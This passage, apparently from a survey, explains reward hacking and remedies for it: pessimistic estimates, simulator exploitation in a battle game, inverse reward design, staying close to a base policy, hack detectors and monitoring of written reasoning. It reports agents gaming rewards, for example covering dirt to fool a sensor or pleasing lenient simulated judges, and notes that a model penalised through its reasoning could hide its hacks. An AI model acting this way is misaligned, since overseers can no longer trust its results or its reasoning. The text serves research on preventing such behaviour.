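A pessimistic estimate subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the expected reward, so a policy gains less from actions with few records. Suppose the pump's log has 400 records of cleaning the filter, with an average gain of 40 litres, and 4 records of replacing a valve, with an average gain of 55 litres. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 30 litres, the standard errors are $30/\sqrt{400} = 1.5$ and $30/\sqrt{4} = 15$ litres.

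| Allowance | Clean the filter | Replace the valve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 55 | Valve |
| One standard error | 38.5 | 40 | Valve |
| Two standard errors | 37 | 25 | Filter |

If the four good results were luck and a new valve really adds 20 litres, the larger allowance prevents a loss of 20 litres a day. If the valve really adds 55, the allowance causes a loss of 15 litres a day. That loss can continue indefinitely, because a system that never replaces the valve never collects the records that would correct its mistake.

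The variance penalty that Swaminathan and Joachims used has a similar effect, but it estimates uncertainty from the same log, so faults in the log can distort the penalty too. In the four-case example, the ordinary estimator's terms for the copying policy are 2, 2, 2 and 2, which have no variance, so the penalty is zero. The terms for the policy that copies two actions are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so it gets a penalty even though its estimate of 1 is correct.

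*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes MOReL, a 2020 method that applies pessimism in a simulator by sending the simulated agent to a state it can never leave whenever the simulator is too uncertain about what comes next. The paper contrasts this with methods such as R-Max, which steer the agent towards uncertain regions so that it can learn about them. That approach makes sense only if real trials are practical.

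*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of simulators for robots, treats the right degree of caution as an open question. A strict limit discards useful simulated experience, while a loose one admits states the simulator can't predict.

### A collapse invisible inside the simulator

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured how a policy's real results changed while it trained in a learned simulator. The policy controlled five heroes in a battle game and practised in simulated episodes of 1,400 steps. After each update, it also played 60 real games from one side of the map against the game's built-in program. In two training runs, it repeatedly improved to about 30 wins and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Lowering the learning rate did not prevent these drops.

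None of the measures taken inside the simulator tracked the collapse in real wins. Simulated reward had a correlation of 0.23 with real wins, and no other simulator measure had a correlation stronger than 0.37 in either direction. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to avoid battles because the reward penalised deaths and the simulator gave too much experience for staying safe.

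The simulator predicted the right number of destroyed towers when Kieto tested it on games like those in its training data. But in games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number. After 200 steps, its predictions of heroes' and towers' health were worse than assuming nothing had changed. Training had led the policy into situations that the original records barely covered.

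Kieto then kept retraining the simulator on the policy's latest real games, which cut its estimate of destroyed towers to 1.16 times the real number. Kieto also took a policy that won 53% of its real games and trained it separately in fixed copies of the old and new simulators. Its win rate was 49.0% after training in the old one and 58.2% after training in the new one. The full system also dropped the penalty for deaths and discouraged the policy from moving far from the version with the best real results. It won 70.2% of 600 real games that had not influenced any earlier choice.

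Even with the simulator, the project needed about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. It did not repeat the main training runs, and it used only one opponent. All the win rates are for the favoured side of the map. The policy never won from the other side, but neither did the opponent when it played against itself.

Some of the simulator's remaining errors resemble the policy's weaknesses. Even after retraining, simulated heroes died less than half as often as real ones, and the policy lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto suggests that the policy learned to take risks that were safe only in the simulator, but calls this an inference because the policy had played in much the same way before retraining.

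Exploitation is not inevitable. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. It attributes this to planning only a few steps ahead and replanning after every real step, which fits the result on safe horizons. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing whether a simulator ranks policies correctly and leads to real improvement, as well as whether its predictions look realistic.

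### Simulated users

Developers of chatbots and customer-service agents often use a language model to play the user, as Liang and colleagues did with their shoppers. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that many of these simulated users agree with the agent's mistakes, so an agent can learn to win their approval without completing the task.

One remedy is to base the reward on the outcome rather than on a judge's approval. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *LOGIGEN* that an agent rewarded by a language-model judge may learn to hold convincing conversations without making the right changes to the database. They instead base the reward on how the final state of the database compares with the correct one.

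Another approach is to make the simulated user more like a person. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a model on human conversations and on 13 patterns of realistic user behaviour. Across eight environments, agents that practised with this model outperformed those that practised with the general-purpose model GPT-5.5. The advantage held for all nine user models in the test, none of which was used in training. Those nine users were also simulated, so the comparison does not measure how much the agents would improve with real people.

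## Remedies that apply to any imperfect reward rule

Freezing a baseline or retraining a simulator helps only if the designer knows that it is the weak point. Often she knows only that her reward rule is probably wrong somewhere. Several remedies don't require her to find the error, but each relies on an assumption instead.

| Remedy | What it relies on | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
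| Infer the intent behind the stated reward | The rule works well in the settings the designer had in mind | Small grid maps |
| Penalise departures from known behaviour | The stated and intended rewards are correlated under that behaviour | Simulators and one language-model task |
| Stop training early | Someone can tell when results start to get worse | Simulators and a language model with 7 billion parameters |
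| Discount uncertain rewards | Estimates disagree where the reward is wrong | Grids and simulated robots |
| Cap a measure of cheating | The measure covers every way to cheat | One 5-by-5 grid |
| Detect hacks | Someone can supply labelled examples | Transcripts of language-model agents |
| Patch each exploit | Someone notices the exploit | Game simulators |

Detection is the only remedy with evidence from the largest models. Some of that evidence comes from using the models to judge transcripts, and some comes from OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol.

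### Reading the reward as evidence of intent

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as its definition. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to cross dirt and grass on its way to a target, so she writes a rule that favours short routes and dirt paths. The robot then meets lava, which the rule doesn't cover, and may drive through it if it follows the rule literally.

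They describe a reward by a list of weights $w$ on features of a route, such as the number of squares of each terrain. Let $\tilde w$ be the stated weights, and let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the routes that the robot would take under $\tilde w$ on the map the designer had in mind. The better these routes score under the true weights $w$, the more likely she is to have written $\tilde w$:

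$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}, \qquad P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\, P(w)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every rule she could have written. The second formula is Bayes' rule, where $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the stated reward.

Suppose her map has two routes, one over 6 squares of dirt and one over 4 squares of grass, and her rule leads the robot over the dirt. Under one candidate for her true weights, each square of dirt scores −1 and each square of grass scores −2, so the routes score −6 and −8. Under a second candidate, every square scores −1, so the routes score −6 and −4. If $\beta = 1$ and she could only have written a rule for one route or the other, her choice has a probability of 88% under the first candidate and 12% under the second. If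 the robot initially gave the two candidates equal probability, it now gives 88% to the first, in which she dislikes grass.

The map has no lava, so the lava weight affects none of these numbers. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the stated rule, even if the rule's lava weight is zero.

How the robot uses this uncertainty matters as much as having it. Suppose it considers three lava weights equally likely, and each square of dirt carries a penalty of 1. It can take a shortcut over 2 squares of lava and 2 of dirt, or a detour over 8 squares of dirt.

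| Lava weight | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| −1 | −4 | −8 |
| 8 | 14 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −22 | −8 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the shortcut, as it would if it were certain that the lava weight was −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which is the detour.

In grid tests, the cautious robot avoided lava that the literal robot drove into. It also passed a test for reward hacking. In that test, two sensors always agreed during design, but on the new map one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The stated rule relied on one sensor, but a rule that relied on the other would have produced the same routes during design, so the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

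In a harder test, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. It did worse when the designer based the reward on the output of a classifier she had trained to recognise dirt, grass and targets. The robot then had the harder task of finding a weighted sum of the raw measurements that explained routes planned from the classifier's labels, and it also had to estimate how uncertain that sum was.

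The worst case also depends on the reference point. If the robot measures every route relative to one particular route, that route scores zero under every candidate, and the robot takes it unless another route is better under all of them. The researchers got the best results by measuring relative to the average route on the original map, which makes the robot prefer what is familiar. They acknowledge that such a robot would avoid an unforeseen pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest that it ask the designer about such cases.

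The method assumes that the rule works in the setting its designer wrote it for. The CoastRunners score failed on the course its designers used. If they had applied the method there, circling the lagoon would have counted as evidence of what they wanted.

### Staying close to behaviour where the proxy works

Laidlaw and colleagues' test for hackability relies on a base policy under which the stated and intended rewards rise and fall together. The same idea can be used to limit hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes that method and extends it.

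The stated reward $R$ is $r$-correlated with the intended reward $R^*$ if their correlation under the base policy is $r$, for some $r$ above zero. This correlation is the average of $R \times R^*$ under the base policy, after each reward is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy. The two rewards can still differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches.

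Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and let $\mu_b$ be the same for the base policy. The distance between the two policies is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_b(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)}$$

Suppose the base policy splits its time evenly between two pumps. A policy that spends 60% of its time at one and 40% at the other has a distance of 0.04. If the base policy instead pumps water in a circle 1% of the time and a new policy does so 50% of the time, the distance is about 24. If the new policy ever does something the base policy never does, the distance is infinite.

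To see why this distance limits the damage, split the stated reward into $r$ times the intended reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with it. Under the base policy the error averages zero. Under a new policy it can average at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Writing $J$ for the average reward per step, weighted by $\mu_\pi$, we get

$$J_{R^*}(\pi) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\Big[J_R(\pi) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big]$$

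The base policy scores 0 on both rewards, so a positive right-hand side guarantees an improvement over it. Laidlaw and colleagues train the system to maximise the quantity in brackets.

A limit on how much the system's choices change within each state would be weaker than a limit on the distance above, because small changes add up. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, the base policy has a 0.1% chance of going through a one-way door and the new policy has a 5% chance. The probabilities differ by only 4.9 percentage points at any step, but by the end, 99% of the new policy's episodes are on the far side of the door, compared with 10% of the base policy's. The reward depends on where the system spends its time, which the distance above measures directly.

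### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues ask how low the intended reward could be, given only its correlation with the stated one. They train the system to maximise this worst case, which works out as

$$r\,J_R(\pi) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - J_R(\pi)^2}$$

The subtraction under the last square root makes this a tighter guarantee than the earlier one. Part of the change in behaviour is what raised the stated reward, and an error that is uncorrelated with the stated reward can't exploit that part. For example, here are the guarantees for two policies that both raise the stated reward by one standard deviation, with $r = 0.8$:

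| Distance $\chi^2$ from the base policy | Guarantee from the earlier bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.43 | −0.40 |

The stated reward does not distinguish between these policies, but only the first is certain to improve on the base policy.

The researchers compared the methods on five tasks, with five training runs each. Three were the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. The others were a tomato-watering grid and a language-model task in which a reward model with 70 million parameters stood in for one with 8 billion. Policies trained on the worst case had better worst-case scores than policies trained with the earlier method, as expected, since the new method maximises that score. Their intended reward was competitive.

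In a broader check on the traffic and pandemic tasks, the researchers drew 1,000 possible intended rewards at each of several correlation levels and scored the finished policies on all of them. The new method had the highest average score and the least variation over a wide range of levels. A variant that assumed the intended reward was a weighted sum of known features did best at some levels, but lost its advantage when the intended reward used features missing from training. The variant also shows the designer which weights would hurt the policy most, so she can see what to fix in the rule.

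Both methods need a value for $r$, which nobody can measure without the intended reward. The earlier method used the value that gave the best intended reward in testing, which would be impossible in practice. Liu and colleagues chose the value with the best worst-case score. Their chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, but they know of no principled way to find the right one.

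The distance is also hard to estimate. A network estimates how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the base policy does, but the original method trained this network too little. Policies therefore still entered situations that the base policy never reached, where the penalty should have been unlimited. More training greatly reduced this. The evaluation excluded those episodes from the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately, so the scores don't cover the situations where a proxy is least reliable.

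### Stopping before results get worse

Another way to stay close to known behaviour is to stop training early. If a designer has a value for $r$, she can compute the worst case for each saved version of the policy and keep the version with the best worst case. In the table above, she would keep the first policy and discard the second, even though the second might actually be better.

Without such a bound, she has to check the intended outcome during training. Cheng and colleagues took the best saved version of a language model that later collapsed, and Kieto chose between versions of a policy by their results in real games.

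Early stopping can't help if training makes things worse from the start. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, this happened when hacks initially made up half of the passing answers, and the untrained version was the best.

### Discounting rewards that estimates disagree about

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) lowers the weight of a reward when there is reason to doubt it. One reason is that several networks disagree in their estimates of an action's value, which suggests that the system has little experience of that action. The other is that the people who rated the action disagree, which suggests that the goal is unclear.

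A simple version would subtract one standard deviation from the average rating. Suppose three people rate two robots. The first hides rubbish under a rug and is rated 8, 5 and 2. The second takes a little of the rubbish to the bin, and all three people rate it 4. The first robot has the higher average, 5 against 4, but after the subtraction it scores 2 and the second still scores 4.

This depends on Singha's explicit assumption that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. If all three people see only the tidy floor and give the robot an 8, the method subtracts nothing. The judges who watched the robot hand from a single camera angle could have agreed in the same way. The method therefore helps only with errors that make the judges disagree.

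Singha reports that the method produced up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid tests than other training methods did. It also kept safety violations close to zero with 10% to 30% noise added to the ratings. The raters were three synthetic annotators, so the tests don't show whether disagreement among real people would point to the right errors. Singha also proves that training with the discount settles on a single solution, but not that this solution is the intended one.

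### Putting a hard limit on cheating

A constraint limits some unwanted quantity, however much reward the system could earn by exceeding the limit. Osei tested a related method on the cleaning task in which an agent had made a dirt sensor register clean squares without cleaning anything. The 5-by-5 grid has four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor registers a square as clean as soon as the agent covers the dirt or picks it up.

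The cost is 1 each time the agent covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every patch that disappears from the sensor has been delivered, covered or kept, so

$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

If a program keeps the agent's cost from ever exceeding $K$, deliveries must be at least the sensor gain minus $K$. With a limit of 1, an agent that clears three patches from the sensor must have delivered at least two. The limit doesn't make the agent do any work, though, because an agent that stands still satisfies the equation with zero sensor gain, zero deliveries and zero cost.

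Osei proved this result for a hard limit but trained the agent with a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost. The agent stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four patches. The paper says the agent abandoned none, but it reports a sensor gain of 3 and a cost of 1. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have picked up one patch and never delivered it.

Besides the penalty, the experiment added demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the original agent. So the penalty may have removed the reason to cheat, while the agent learned from the demonstrations what to do instead.

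A limit like this gives a firm guarantee, but only against cheating that the cost covers. Osei built the grid with exactly two ways to cheat, but a designer who doesn't know the flaws in her rule can't write a cost that covers them, so constraints are less general than they first appear.

### Detecting hacks cheaply

Detection means checking what the system did for hacks, without changing the reward rule. One common method is to have a large language model read the transcript of each run, but this is expensive when there are many runs. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a much smaller network, with about 14 million parameters, on a laptop. The network converts each transcript into 128 numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to runs with similar labels. The labels record whether the agent earned the reward, whether it hacked and whether it had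 been instructed to hack. A simple classifier then uses the numbers to separate hacks from honest runs.

The table shows the share of hacks that each detector caught when it was set to raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs.

| Detector | With the agent's written reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models as judges | 62% | 44% |
| Small detector | 83% | 9% |
| Small detector, retrained without the reasoning | Not applicable | 23% |

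The judges' figures come from the full dataset. On the cleaned data that the small detector used, a judge given the reasoning caught 71% of hacks. Belenky and colleagues estimate that a judge costs about a cent per transcript and their detector about a ten-thousandth of a cent, but the judge's figure is a list price and the detector's covers only electricity.

The detector may do less well on hacks that agents attempt without being told to. The agents in the hacked runs were told to hack, and a language model later rewrote their messages to remove references to those instructions. The dataset's description doesn't mention any such rewriting for honest runs, so the detector could have learned to recognise the rewriting as well as the hacking.

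False alarms also matter more when hacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs are hacks, a detector with these rates flags 83 of the hacks and 495 legitimate runs. Only about one in seven flagged runs is a hack, so someone still has to check each one.

### Watching the written reasoning

Both kinds of detector did much better when they could read the agent's reasoning. Models often write out their plans, and a written plan to cheat is easier to spot than the same plan hidden in a series of ordinary commands. But this works only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

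Making the monitor part of the reward could undermine the monitor. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the hack or by not mentioning it. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector failed in a similar way once they used it as a penalty. It is safer to use a monitor to find problems that people then fix.

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record can't reveal hacks, and a similar result holds for removing them. Suppose a verifier passes two answers, A and B, and only one is correct. An update that makes B rarer reduces hacks if A is correct, but it reduces correct answers if B is. So no method based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, even when the designer knows that some answers are hacks.

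### Patching one exploit at a time

Designers often wait for an exploit to appear and then change the reward or the environment to remove it. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover are sometimes cited as an example of this going wrong. Dharna and colleagues write in their collection that after the developers patched the shield exploit, the agents broke the simulator itself. The agents ran outside the area where the learning program controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought well on their behalf.

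Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, remembers a different order. In his account, which the same paper quotes, the boundary exploit appeared in the first experiments, which had no reward shaping. The shield exploit depended on an added reward for damage, so it seems to belong to a different set of runs. If he is right, the boundary exploit was not a response to the patch.

His version is still a useful warning. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight until they watched them play. They fixed the problem by changing how the simulator handled its boundary, so the built-in player could no longer step in. They could also have penalised the agents for leaving the area, but the fault wasn't in the reward.

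A game of hide-and-seek shows more clearly how one exploit can follow another. The first version had no outer boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going too far outside it. The seekers later learned to climb onto boxes and ride them over the hiders' defences, which was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner of the play area at the right angle went through the outer wall, where the seekers could no longer use it.
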